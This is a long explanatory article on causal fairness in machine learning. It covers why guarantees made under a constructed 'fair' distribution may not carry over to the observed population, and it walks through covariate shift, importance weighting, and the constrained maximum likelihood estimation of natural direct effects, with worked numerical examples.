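# Covariate shift and fair prediction: why guarantees under a fair distribution fail on the observed population

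## The observed population and the fair world

Fair prediction is a branch of machine learning that studies how to make predictions about people without discriminating by race, gender or similar characteristics. A prediction might be whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether an applicant will do well in a job. Employers, banks and criminal courts use such predictions, and some uses have led to lawsuits. The software company Workday must face claims in California that its AI tools unlawfully screened out job applicants, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

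A bank that wants to automate its lending trains a model on records of past applications and decisions. If loan officers used to turn down qualified Black applicants, the records contain those refusals. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016) point out in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* that a model built on such records will probably pick up the discriminatory pattern and apply it to new people. Deleting the race column does not prevent this, because other columns, such as zip code, carry some of the same information.

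One family of methods trains a predictor for a hypothetical "fair world", a population that resembles the real one except that race or gender no longer has the effect people object to. The modeller can show that the predictor does not discriminate in that population. But real loan applicants come from the same population as the historical records, and past discrimination may have shaped their incomes and addresses. Showing that the predictor is also fair to them requires a separate argument.

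### Distributions and guarantees

A predictor takes a person's features (X), such as income, education and zip code, and guesses an outcome (Y), such as repayment. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) uses hiring as its running example. The employer has résumés and demographic details for both past employees and new applicants, but knows later job success only for past employees. Each new applicant is a *new instance*, a person whose features the employer knows and whose outcome it wants to predict.

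A *distribution* gives the probability of every combination of features X and outcome Y. It always factors as p(X, Y) = p(X) p(Y | X). The first factor, p(X), is how common people with each set of features are. The second, the *conditional distribution* p(Y | X), is how likely each outcome is among people with the same features.

Most guarantees about predictors concern averages, and an average depends on how common each kind of person is. Suppose a lender's predictor errs for 2% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones. The overall error rate is 3.8% if 90% of applicants are salaried but 11% if half are, even though the predictor treats each applicant the same way in both cases. A *fairness guarantee* is a proved or enforced limit on an unfair effect or on the gap between groups. It usually limits an average too, so it holds for one particular distribution.

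### Causal graphs and the natural direct effect

To identify which effect is unfair, many researchers use *causal graphs*, diagrams in which an arrow runs from each cause to whatever it directly affects. Most of what follows needs only a graph with three variables, which has the path A → M → Y and the arrow A → Y. A is the *sensitive attribute*, a feature such as race or gender whose influence on a prediction may be discriminatory. M is a *mediator*, a feature that A influences and that influences the outcome Y. In hiring, A might be gender, M the applicant's qualifications and Y the decision to hire. Gender can then affect the decision through qualifications, or directly, when the employer reacts to gender itself.

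A causal graph also represents what happens when somebody intervenes. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a lawn sprinkler. Seeing that a sprinkler has run for ten minutes is evidence about the season, because people water their lawns more in some seasons than in others. Switching it on yourself gives no such evidence. The *potential outcome* Y(a) is the value Y would take if an intervention set A to a, possibly contrary to fact. Every applicant has one potential outcome as a woman and another as a man, and nobody ever observes both.

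Potential outcomes can tell a very different story from raw rates. Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, made up a hiring dataset in which the sensitive attribute is a past criminal conviction. Half the people are men. Of the men 99% have a conviction, and of the women 1%. The employer hires as follows:

| | With a conviction | Without a conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 6% | 20% |
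| Women | 1% | 5% |

Overall, the employer hires 5.95% of the people with convictions and 5.15% of those without, so comparing hiring rates shows almost no difference. In a trial that assigned convictions at random, the same employer would hire 3.5% of the people with convictions and 12.5% of those without. This penalty is not visible in the raw rates because nearly all the people with convictions are men, whom this employer prefers.

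Often people object to only part of an effect. Judea Pearl, whose work on causation Nabi and Shpitser build on, took his criterion from a 1996 American court ruling on employment discrimination. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper he first presented in 2001, turned this into a formula. Write a' for the baseline value of the sensitive attribute, M(a') for the value the mediator would take under that baseline, and Y(a, M(a')) for the outcome if A were a while the mediator stayed at M(a'). The *natural direct effect* is then

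E[Y(a, M(a'))] − E[Y(a')],

where E stands for the average over the population. With "man" as the baseline, it is the change in men's hiring rate if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them. A toy example in the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) puts numbers on it. Had all the candidates been men, the employer would have hired 9 in 12. Had it treated them as women, but with the education and hobbies they would have had as men, it would have hired 8 in 12. The natural direct effect is −1/12, which counts as direct discrimination against women.

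The mixed quantity Y(a, M(a')) combines one gender for the employer with another for the person's own education, a combination no real person has. Nabi and Shpitser give a physical example of such a combination. Smoking delivers both nicotine and smoke, and if only the smoke causes lung cancer, a nicotine patch gives someone a smoker's nicotine with a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer. In hiring, the closest equivalent is an experiment in which researchers send out identical résumés under names that employers associate with different races.

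Whether anyone can compute this effect from ordinary records depends on the graph. Statisticians call an effect *identified* if, given the assumed causal graph, they can compute it from the observed distribution. For the three-variable graph, with no hidden common causes, Pearl showed that the natural direct effect equals

Σₘ ( E[Y | a, m] − E[Y | a', m] ) p(m | a').

The measure of discrimination is an average of the gaps between women's and men's hiring rates at each level of qualification m, weighted by the share of men at each level. Its value can therefore change when the distribution of men's qualifications changes.

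### Fair and unfair paths

With several mediators, the sensitive attribute can affect the outcome along more paths. A *path-specific effect* is the part of the attribute's effect that travels along chosen paths. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes it as the difference in the outcome when a change in the attribute may propagate only over the chosen path, and treats the direct effect as the special case of a path with one arrow.

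Nabi and Shpitser's example is a labour agency that hires for construction work. Gender may affect the hiring decision (Y) in three ways: directly, through the number of children an applicant has (M), and through the result of a strength test (W). They regard the first two routes as unfair because employers should not react to gender itself, and bearing children should not harm women's careers. They accept the third because the job requires strength. If we assume for simplicity that the number of children does not affect the test result, the unfair effect is E[Y(a, M(a), W(a'))] − E[Y(a')]. In the first term, the direct route and the number of children are set by the new gender a, while the test result stays as it would be under the baseline gender a'.

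For an accounting job, the same strength test would be hard to defend. The graph can show that a path exists, and the records can show how strong it is, but somebody has to judge whether it is acceptable. Nabi and Shpitser call this choice a "domain specific issue", and Nabi and colleagues add that it needs input from policymakers, legal experts or the public. For loans, Zhang and colleagues treat the path from race through zip code as discriminatory and the path through income as explainable, because a bank may reasonably refuse someone who earns little. Kaddour and colleagues describe a case from the University of California, Berkeley, which rejected women more often than men because women applied to more competitive departments. They do not regard that effect of gender as unfair, though someone who asked why women and men chose different departments might disagree.

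American employment law makes a similar distinction. *Mind the Gap* (2024) interprets the doctrine of disparate treatment causally, as forbidding a direct effect of the protected attribute on the outcome. The doctrine of disparate impact covers practices that look neutral but harm a protected group. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) describes an exception to it for "business necessity", which lets an employer use a variable that correlates with race or sex if the variable is relevant to the job.

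Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, do not accept this sorting of paths. They argue for a world in which the protected attribute has no direct or indirect effect on the outcome. Many laws, they reason, require decision-makers to treat two people as equal if they differ only in a protected attribute, so the attribute's consequences, such as less schooling, should be removed too. As a claim about law this seems too broad, given the business necessity defense. They do grant that equality always rests on a normative stipulation, and *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) notes that the framework has an adjusted version for paths that society deems admissible. If the path through income is legitimate, the fair world keeps the income gap between racial groups. Treating no path as legitimate removes that gap, which makes the people in the fair world much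 less like the people who apply for loans.

A more basic problem is that "had she been a man" may not mean anything. Kaddour and colleagues relate a thought experiment about a pregnant woman whose job application fails. Her counterpart could be someone who was born male, someone the employer took for a man, or a pregnant man. Several social scientists and philosophers doubt that race or gender is something one can intervene on. The natural direct effect in hiring is perhaps the easiest to defend, because it only requires imagining that the employer reads a different name on the form. Effects that run through a whole upbringing require imagining much more.

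### Two distributions, p and p*

Once the unfair paths are chosen, Nabi and Shpitser work with two distributions. The *observed distribution*, p, is the one that the training data and the people awaiting a prediction come from. The *fair distribution*, p*, is hypothetical, so no one can collect data from it. Among distributions that keep the unfair path-specific effect within limits the user sets, usually at or near zero, it is the closest to p by KL divergence, a measure of distance between distributions. Nabi and Shpitser approximate p* by fitting a statistical model to the data under that constraint, and they compute predictions from p* instead of p. *Privilege Scores* (2025) uses a related notion of a fair world and also notes that this world can only be approximated in practice.

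Nabi and Shpitser argue that guarantees made in the fair distribution p* "will not translate to draws from p", the observed distribution, a problem they thought Zhang and colleagues had missed. Zhang and colleagues repair the training data until the unfair effects fall below a threshold, and they wrote that predictors built on the repaired data would not discriminate. But they leave new instances unchanged, and these come from p, which still contains the discrimination. Nabi and Shpitser instead map each new instance to a version of it that could have come from p*, and predict from that version.

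The earlier paper reports one repair that carried over to unrepaired data and one that did not. Zhang and colleagues used census records in which sex affects recorded income partly through marital status, a path they classed as unfair. The effect along this path was 0.175, above a threshold of 0.05. They repaired only the training data, trained two standard classifiers on it, and measured the effect in the predictions for the unrepaired test data. It was 0.041 for one classifier and 0.042 for the other, so the repair carried over in this case. They ran the same test on an older method by Feldman and colleagues. That method had reduced the effect to 0.050 in the training data, but the effect in the predictions was 0.167 and 0.168, almost as large as before the repair.

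The results probably differ because the methods change different things. Zhang and colleagues change only how the decision depends on the features. The older method changes the features themselves, and its classifiers are then applied to people with unmodified features. If this explanation is right, Nabi and Shpitser's warning applies most strongly when the fair distribution contains different people, and less when it contains the same people with different decisions.

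Nabi and Shpitser compare the problem to *covariate shift*, a change in the distribution of the features while the relation of outcome to features stays the same. In their comparison, p* corresponds to the training population and p to the population on which the predictor is used. They claim only that the reasons are "similar", and the likeness is partial. In ordinary covariate shift, both populations exist and the modeller would prefer them to match, whereas here the modeller has created the mismatch on purpose. The relation of outcome to features may also change. For example, if a direct effect of gender on hiring is removed, a man and a woman with the same qualifications no longer have different chances of being hired. Bothmann and colleagues raise the same possibility for predicting reoffending, where income and place of residence might matter to a different degree in the fair world than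 in the real one.

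## Covariate shift: why results from one population fail on another

"Covariate" is another word for a feature. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) is about data whose covariates follow a different distribution from those of the whole population, as happens in sample surveys. A telephone survey during office hours, for instance, reaches too many retired people. If respondents answer as others in their group would, the survey still gets the right answers from each group, even though its mix of respondents is wrong.

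In machine learning, the *source* is the population the training data came from, and the *target* is the population the model will make predictions about. Their distributions are pₛ and pₜ. Under covariate shift, pₛ(x) and pₜ(x) differ, but p(y | x) is the same in both populations. The modeller usually has features x from both populations but outcomes y only from the source, as when an employer chooses among new applicants.

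### Other kinds of shift

In *label shift*, the distribution of outcomes p(y) changes while p(x | y), the distribution of features among people with a given outcome, stays the same. Suppose 80% of people with flu have a fever, as do 10% of people without it. If 5% of a clinic's patients have flu, a patient with a fever has a 30% chance of having it. If an epidemic raises the share of patients with flu to 30%, that chance rises to 77%. The fever rates in both groups are the same as before, but p(y | x) has changed, so a predictor from before the epidemic gives the wrong probabilities.

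The relation p(y | x) can also change directly, which researchers call *concept shift*. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) gives the example of predicting which American households receive food stamps. States have different eligibility rules, so households with the same features can have different chances of receiving them in different states.

Reddy and colleagues trace these shifts to a hidden cause whose distribution differs between the populations. Covariate shift occurs when the hidden cause directly affects only the features, and the features affect the outcome. Label shift occurs when it directly affects only the outcome, and the outcome affects the features. They think the hidden cause usually affects both directly. A recession, for example, lowers people's incomes and may also make default more likely at any given income, so p(x) and p(y | x) can change together.

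Without outcomes from the target population, a modeller cannot tell covariate shift from label shift, because p(x) generally changes under both. Covariate shift is therefore an assumption that the modeller must justify from knowledge of how the two populations arose.

### Importance weighting

If the assumption holds, the modeller can compute a predictor's average loss on the target, its *target risk*, without any target outcomes. Let r(x) be the predictor's average loss among people with features x. It depends only on the predictor and on p(y | x), so it is the same in both populations. Multiplying and dividing by pₛ(x) gives

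Σₓ pₜ(x) r(x) = Σₓ pₛ(x) · [pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)] · r(x).

The left side is the target risk. The right side is an average over the source, with each person's loss multiplied by the *importance weight* w(x) = pₜ(x)/pₛ(x).

In the lender example, the predictor errs for 2% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones. Suppose 90% of past applicants were salaried, but only half of new ones are. A salaried applicant's weight is then 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and a self-employed applicant's is 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted source average is 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% = 11%, which is the predictor's error rate on the new applicants.

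The derivation uses the same r(x) on both sides, so it fails if p(y | x) changes. This is one reason why weighting alone does not correct the mismatch between a fair world and the observed population. The derivation also requires the *support condition*, which is that pₛ(x) must be above zero wherever pₜ(x) is, so the source must contain every kind of person found in the target. Suppose the new applicants are 45% salaried, 45% self-employed and 10% students, and the lender has no records of students. The weights are then 0.5 and 4.5, and the weighted average is 9.9%. The true error rate could be anywhere from 9.9%, if the predictor never errs on students, to 19.9%, if it always does. More records of the other two groups will not narrow this range.

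*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that where the source has no support, even the question of whether p(y | x) has changed has no clear meaning. The source contains no students, so there is no source p(y | x) to compare with the target's p(y | x) for students.

### Effective sample size

Weighting makes an estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted people dominate the average. A common measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*,

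(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. For large n it is about n divided by the source average of w². In the lender's case that average is 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5² = 2.78, so the effective sample size is 36% of n, and 1,000 records are worth about 360.

The formula leaves out the losses. Here it overstates how informative the past records are, because the self-employed have both the largest weights and the most variable losses. For estimating this error rate, 1,000 past records are only about as informative as 200 records of new applicants.

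The loss grows quickly as the support condition comes closer to failing. If only 1% of past applicants had been self-employed, each self-employed applicant would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be 4% of n.

One remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power λ between 0 and 1. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes the result as more robust but biased. With λ = 0.5, the lender's effective sample size rises from 36% to 80% of n, but the estimated error rate falls from the correct 11% to 6.5%. Modellers commonly choose λ with an information criterion or a weighted form of cross-validation. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) objects that the final predictor then ignores uncertainty about the right amount of correction.

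### When training needs weights

Modellers use the weights to train predictors as well as to evaluate fixed ones. In training, they choose the predictor with the lowest weighted loss. Whether this helps depends on whether the model is *correctly specified*, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true p(y | x).

Suppose a feature x takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and the outcome is always x². In the source, 45% of people have x = 0, 45% have x = 1 and 10% have x = 2. In the target the first and last shares trade places. A straight line cannot pass through all three points, so the best line depends on which points are most common. These are the mean squared errors of three fitted models:

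| | On the source | On the target |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, no weights | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Straight line, importance weights | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Quadratic curve, with or without weights | 0 | 0 |

The weights shift the line's errors to values of x where the target population has few people. The quadratic curve is correct at every x, so it is correct for any mix of people.

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives the general argument for models trained by maximum likelihood, the standard method, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. At each x, using a wrong conditional distribution instead of the true one increases the expected loss by a KL divergence, which is never negative. The true parameters are therefore at least as good as any others at every x, and also on average over any p(x). Shimodaira had shown that in large samples the density ratio is the best weight for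 a misspecified model, while equal weights are best for a correct one. For moderate samples, he placed the best weights between equal weights and the density ratio.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the second half of this result to finite samples. They proved that when the model is correct and the sample is large enough, no method beats unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. The shift still reduces accuracy. In linear regression with d independent features, each with variance 1 in the source, the bound on the excess target error is proportional to (a² + σ²d)/n, where a is the distance between the average person in the source and in the target, and σ² is the variance of each feature in the target. With ten features and no change in variance, moving the average person by three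 standard deviations raises the numerator from 10 to 19. Weighting cannot recover this lost accuracy, which results from the source having few people of the kind that matter most in the target.

Ge and colleagues also proved that in some misspecified cases, unweighted maximum likelihood converges to the wrong answer while the weighted version converges to the right one. Unlike their guarantee for the unweighted version, their guarantee for the weighted version requires an upper limit on the weights.

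Unlike covariate shift, label shift changes p(y | x), so a model that is correct for the source is wrong for the target. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) compared covariate shift with label shift, which it calls "target shift", in simulations. A flexible enough model did as well without weights as with them under covariate shift, but leaving out the weights under label shift, where they depend on y, raised the error for every model.

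### Guarantees at every point and guarantees on average

If a predictor errs for at most 5% of people at every x, it errs for at most 5% of people in any population with the same p(y | x), because the overall error rate is an average of the rates at each x. A guarantee that limits only the average error does not carry over to other populations, as the lender's case shows.

Some guarantees concern only the predictor's output and do not depend on p(y | x). If a hiring model gives men and women the same score at every level of qualification, it does so in every population. But suppose it scores women 4 points lower than equally qualified men at low qualifications and 4 points higher at high ones. The average gap is zero in a population where half of the people have low qualifications, and 2.4 points against women in one where 80% do.

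An average guarantee carries over in a weaker form if no weight exceeds W. Each loss is then multiplied by at most W, so the target risk is at most W times the source risk. For the lender, this bound is 5 × 3.8% = 19%, well above the actual risk of 11%.

### Estimating the weights

In practice the modeller has to estimate the weights from two samples of features. Estimating pₛ(x) and pₜ(x) separately and dividing tends to work poorly because densities are hard to estimate, according to *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*. Other methods estimate the ratio directly.

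A simple way to estimate the importance weights, which *JAWS* (2022) uses, is to train a classifier to tell source from target. Suppose the modeller pools 1,000 past applicants (source) and 1,000 new ones (target). Among the salaried, 500 are new and 900 are past, so the odds of being new are 0.56. Among the self-employed, 500 are new and 100 are past, so the odds are 5. These odds equal the importance weights. If the two samples differ in size, the odds are off by a constant factor, which disappears when the modeller rescales the weights.

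Other methods choose weights that make certain averages in the source equal to those in the target. Matching too few averages can mislead. In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) give the example of a source split evenly between −1 and +1 and a target split evenly between −2 and +2. Both have mean zero, but they have no values in common. Their method divides each feature and the predictor's output into ten bins, then matches the share of people in each bin to the target. Among the weights that achieve this, they choose those that keep the weighted data closest to the original by KL divergence, which keeps the weights as even as possible.

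They tested it on 292 shifts, made by splitting three tabular datasets on one feature at a time. For the most harmful shifts, their estimates of the target error were off by 0.009 on average. The classifier method was off by 0.026, and kernel mean matching, an older method based on averages, was off by 0.111.

Every feature that shifts adds variation to the weights, even one that has nothing to do with the outcome. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect on error in a simple model where each feature's shift has a strength τ between −1 and 1. Each irrelevant feature multiplies the leading term of the excess error by 1 + τ²/3, so ten of them with τ = 0.9 multiply it by about eleven. Their remedy is to learn a short summary of the features that retains what matters for the outcome, and then weight on that summary.

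Any of these methods can fail if the target data is missing a feature. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) notes that such methods typically need target data on the variables behind the shift, and calls this requirement unrealistic.

### Bounds and an impossibility

Researchers have also tried to bound the target error without estimating weights, using a distance between the two populations. The best-known bounds go back to work by Ben-David, Mansour and others in the 2000s, and Amoukou and colleagues use one of them. Two predictors may disagree more often in one population than in the other. The distance in this bound, the *discrepancy*, is the largest such difference between the source and the target for any pair of predictors in the class the modeller is considering.

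The proof takes three steps. Let h be the predictor in use and f any other in the class.

1. The target error of h is at most the target error of f plus the rate at which h and f disagree in the target.
2. That rate is at most their disagreement rate in the source plus the discrepancy.
3. Their disagreement rate in the source is at most the source error of h plus the source error of f.

Adding these up gives

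target error of h ≤ source error of h + discrepancy + λ,

where λ now stands for the source error plus the target error of whichever f makes that sum smallest. It is small only if a single predictor does well in both populations.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose the lender's model uses only the type of employment, and the lowest possible error rates are 2% for salaried applicants and 20% for the others. Two predictors that disagree only about salaried applicants disagree for 90% of the source and 50% of the target, so the discrepancy is 40 points. λ is 3.8 + 11 = 14.8 points. Adding the source error of 3.8% gives a bound of 58.6% on the target error, which is actually 11%. Computing λ also requires target outcomes, so the modeller has to assume that λ is small.

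No method can avoid assumptions of this kind. Amoukou and colleagues call adaptation ill-posed when the target may differ from the source in any way. Two targets could then have identical features but opposite outcomes, so that everyone who repays in one defaults in the other. A modeller who has only features from the target gets the same data in both cases and must build the same predictor. Its error rates in the two targets add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. Covariate shift rules out one of the two targets by fixing p(y | x), but only where the source has data, so the argument still applies to the lender's students.

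### Weighting with modern models

According to the theory, weighting matters most for models too simple to fit the data. Modern models are flexible, and in most experiments weighting does little for them. Amoukou and colleagues report that Byrd and Lipton (2019) and Zhai and colleagues (2022) found no gain from weighting in high-capacity models such as large neural networks. Gogolashvili and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, noted that nobody had systematically studied flexible models that were still misspecified. According to Amoukou and colleagues, that paper showed that weighting can help such models.

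*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 adaptation methods on simulated data and on 51 real shifts in images, text, tables and brain signals. On simulated covariate shift, a flexible classifier reached 88% accuracy without adaptation, 85% to 89% with different weighting methods, and 92% when trained on target outcomes. Weighting helped a linear classifier significantly. On the real shifts, weighting made little difference, which Lalou and colleagues attribute partly to failures of the support condition.

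Some alternatives to reweighting people move the source features to resemble the target's. The best of these in the benchmark, a linear mapping, ranked well above no adaptation on the real data, but under simulated covariate shift it cut accuracy from 88% to 73%. Choosing the right method therefore requires knowing the kind of shift, and even a chosen method is difficult to tune without target outcomes. Lalou and colleagues found that when the importance-weighted validation score was near perfect, true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

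Newer results for tabular data are similar. Amoukou and colleagues took XGBoost predictors, which combine many decision trees, and trained them further on extra source data. For the most harmful covariate shifts, the extra data improved performance by 24.2% with equal weights and by 23.5% to 24.7% with different kinds of importance weights. For a linear model that could not fit the data, equal weights barely helped, while importance weights helped substantially.

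A model with better prior training can matter more than the weights. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, tested a neural network that its developers had pretrained on about 130 million synthetic datasets. On two engineering datasets with artificial covariate shift, they applied it without any adjustment and compared it with XGBoost. These are the mean squared errors, with two shifts for each dataset:

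| | XGBoost, no weights | XGBoost, importance weights | TabPFN, no weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise, shift 1 | 11.64 | 11.74 | 3.11 |
| Airfoil noise, shift 2 | 3.57 | 3.60 | 1.65 |
| Concrete strength, shift 1 | 5.73 | 5.28 | 2.56 |
| Concrete strength, shift 2 | 7.80 | 6.99 | 4.95 |

The advantage did not extend to naturally occurring shifts. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) found XGBoost more accurate than the same version of TabPFN on nine datasets from benchmarks of real shifts. The difference was smaller under covariate shift than under concept shift. Neither comparison applies to the newer versions of TabPFN released since then.

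For images, *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026) reports that classic weighting often does worse with deep models and complex data, and studies a variant that computes weights from the network's learned features. Jiao and colleagues' summary-based weighting has a similar aim. On a set of office photographs from four sources, it beat plain training by 15 to 22 percentage points when the networks started from random parameters. When they started from parameters pretrained on a large image collection, it trailed plain training by 10 to 17 points on three of the four targets and led on the fourth. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the photographs may not satisfy the covariate shift assumption.

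Reddy and colleagues give another reason plain training is hard to beat. If hidden causes shift p(x) and p(y | x) together, methods that assume one of them stays fixed will correct for the wrong thing. In experiments by Amoukou and colleagues that changed the mix of outcomes as well as the features, their weights improved XGBoost by 6.2% on the most harmful shifts, and equal weights improved it by 4.2%. Training on the same amount of target data with known outcomes improved it by 49.7%.

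## How a fair distribution is built from unfair data

Nobody can collect data from the fair distribution p*, so the modeller has to construct it from records of the observed distribution p. Nabi and Shpitser do this in four steps:

1. Choose the unfair paths in the causal graph.
2. Write the effect along those paths as a formula that uses only p.
3. Set a lower and an upper limit for the effect.
4. Among all distributions that keep the effect within the limits, find the one closest to p.

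The limits, like the paths, are a policy choice. Zhang and colleagues trace their threshold of 0.05, a difference of five percentage points, to Britain's 1975 legislation on sex discrimination. Nabi and Shpitser note that the same steps could represent affirmative action by using a lower limit to force the effect along chosen paths up instead of down.

### The factors and the plug-in formula

Real datasets usually contain baseline features (C), such as age, which may influence all the other variables. The observed distribution then has four factors:

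p(c, a, m, y) = p(c) p(a | c) p(m | a, c) p(y | a, m, c).

In hiring, the factors of p describe the applicants' ages, the share of women at each age, the qualifications of men and women of each age, and the employer's decisions about applicants with given characteristics. A fair distribution can differ from p in any of these factors. Changing the last one changes the employer's decisions, while changing the third, p(m | a, c), changes the applicants' qualifications.

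The natural direct effect depends on the last two factors, averaged over the baseline features. The simplest way to estimate it is to fit a model for each of those two factors and insert both into the formula:

(1/n) Σᵢ Σₘ ( E[Y | a, m, cᵢ] − E[Y | a', m, cᵢ] ) p(m | a', cᵢ).

The outer sum runs over the n people in the records, and cᵢ is the age of person i. This is the *plug-in* estimator.

### Finding the closest distribution

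The KL divergence of p* from p is

D(p‖p*) = Σ p(z) log( p(z) / p*(z) ),

where z runs over all combinations of c, a, m and y. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and infinite if p* rules out something that happens under p.

The modeller does not know p exactly, but maximum likelihood gets around this. With many records, the average log-probability that a model gives to a record is close to a constant minus D(p‖p*), so the model that makes the records most probable is also the closest to p. Nabi and Shpitser therefore choose the parameters α that

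maximise L(data; α) subject to ε₁ ≤ g(data; α) ≤ ε₂,

where L is the likelihood, or probability, of the records, g is an estimate of the unfair effect, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the limits. This is *constrained maximum likelihood*.

Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply, all equally qualified, and the employer hires 30 of the men and 20 of the women. If gender has no direct effect on hiring, the same hiring rate q must apply to everyone. The likelihood of 50 hires and 50 rejections is q⁵⁰(1 − q)⁵⁰, which is highest at q = 50%. If 90 men and 10 women had applied and been hired at the same rates as before, the best common rate would be 58%. This is closer to the men's 60% because there are more men, so changing their rate lowers the likelihood more than changing the women's rate by the same amount.

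p* is the fair distribution that departs least from the data. This criterion is statistical rather than moral or causal, so p* is not a forecast of what the employer would do after it stopped discriminating. The employer might well hire women at the men's rate, whatever women's share of the applicants.

A mediator adds another complication. Suppose half the applicants are women, and half of each gender are highly qualified. These are the hiring rates in p, and in the closest p* with no natural direct effect when only the employer's decisions may change:

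| | Low qualifications | High qualifications | Average over men's qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, observed | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Women, observed | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Men, in p* | 35% | 54% | 45% |
| Women, in p* | 24% | 65% | 45% |

The direct effect goes from −10 points to zero, but the employer in p* still reacts to gender, favouring men by 11 points among applicants with low qualifications and women by 11 points among those with high ones. The constraint limits only the average gap, and removing the gap at each qualification level would take p* further from the data.

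### Linear models and other easy cases

This problem cannot arise if the model assumes that the gap is the same at every level. In the linear model

Y = w₀ + wₐA + wₘM + w꜀C,

the natural direct effect is simply wₐ. Limiting the effect means limiting one coefficient, and setting it to zero means dropping A from the regression and fitting the rest again.

The second fit changes the other coefficients too. Suppose half the applicants are women, and they score one point lower than men on average on a qualification test, where scores have variance 1 within each gender. The employer's rating is the test score, minus two points if the applicant is a woman. A regression without gender gives each test point a weight of 1.4 instead of 1, because the score is now also a proxy for gender. The average woman's predicted rating is then 1.4 points below the average man's, although the difference in test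 scores accounts for only one point of the gap in the employer's own ratings. The direct effect of gender in p* is zero, but part of the old penalty now acts through the test score, which the modeller classed as a fair path.

For yes-or-no outcomes, modellers often use logistic regression, which is linear in the logarithm of the odds. Nabi and Shpitser note that, under some further assumptions, the direct effect as an odds ratio is about exp(θₐ), where θₐ is the coefficient of A. A ratio of 1 means no effect, so again the modeller only has to limit one coefficient.

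With more flexible models, dropping A and limiting its unfair effect are different operations. Nabi and Shpitser predicted reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida, treating the direct effect of race as unfair and the path through prior convictions as fair. They used BART, which combines many small decision trees and draws them at random in proportion to how well they fit. The direct effect was an odds ratio of 1.3, and they rejected every draw that put it outside the range 0.95 to 1.05. This lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, whereas leaving race out of the outcome model lowered it to 64.0%.

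### Four estimators of the direct effect

The estimator g also determines which factors the optimiser changes, because the optimiser can meet the limits only by adjusting models that appear in g. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser, 2012) describes four estimators of the natural direct effect.

The plug-in estimator uses models of Y and M. *Inverse probability weighting* uses models of A and M. It weights the women's recorded outcomes so that their qualifications match the men's, then subtracts the men's average outcome. The weights contain the ratio p(m | a', c)/p(m | a, c), which is an importance weight with women as the source and men as the target. The *mixed* estimator uses models of A and Y. It predicts how the employer would treat women with the men's recorded qualifications. The *triply robust* estimator uses all three models. It corrects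 the plug-in estimate using the models' errors, and it gives the right answer in large samples if any two of the models are correct.

Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser show that the three estimators that use two models give identical results if all the features are discrete and the models can fit every combination of them. The estimators differ when there are too many features to fit every combination and the modeller has to simplify.

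Nabi and colleagues compared the four in a simulation with 5,000 records and a direct effect of 2.19, which they limited to between −0.05 and 0.05. None of these versions changes p(c), for which each just gives every record the same probability, 1/n. The distances are averages over 100 repetitions:

| Estimator | Factors it constrains | KL divergence of p* from p |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | p(m \| a, c), p(y \| a, m, c) | 0.395 |
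| Inverse probability weighting | p(a \| c), p(m \| a, c) | 0.101 |
| Mixed | p(a \| c), p(y \| a, m, c) | 0.240 |
| Triply robust | p(a \| c), p(m \| a, c), p(y \| a, m, c) | 0.082 |

The small distance for the weighting estimator is less reassuring than it looks. Take the 50 equally qualified men and 50 women again. If s is the share of women according to the model, the weighting estimate of the direct effect is

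0.20/s − 0.30/(1 − s),

where 0.20 and 0.30 are the hired women and hired men as fractions of all applicants. At the true share of 0.5, the estimate is −0.2, the correct value. The optimiser cannot change the recorded outcomes, but it can change s, and at s = 0.4 the estimate is zero. The resulting p* has fewer women in it, and the employer still hires 40% of them and 60% of the men.

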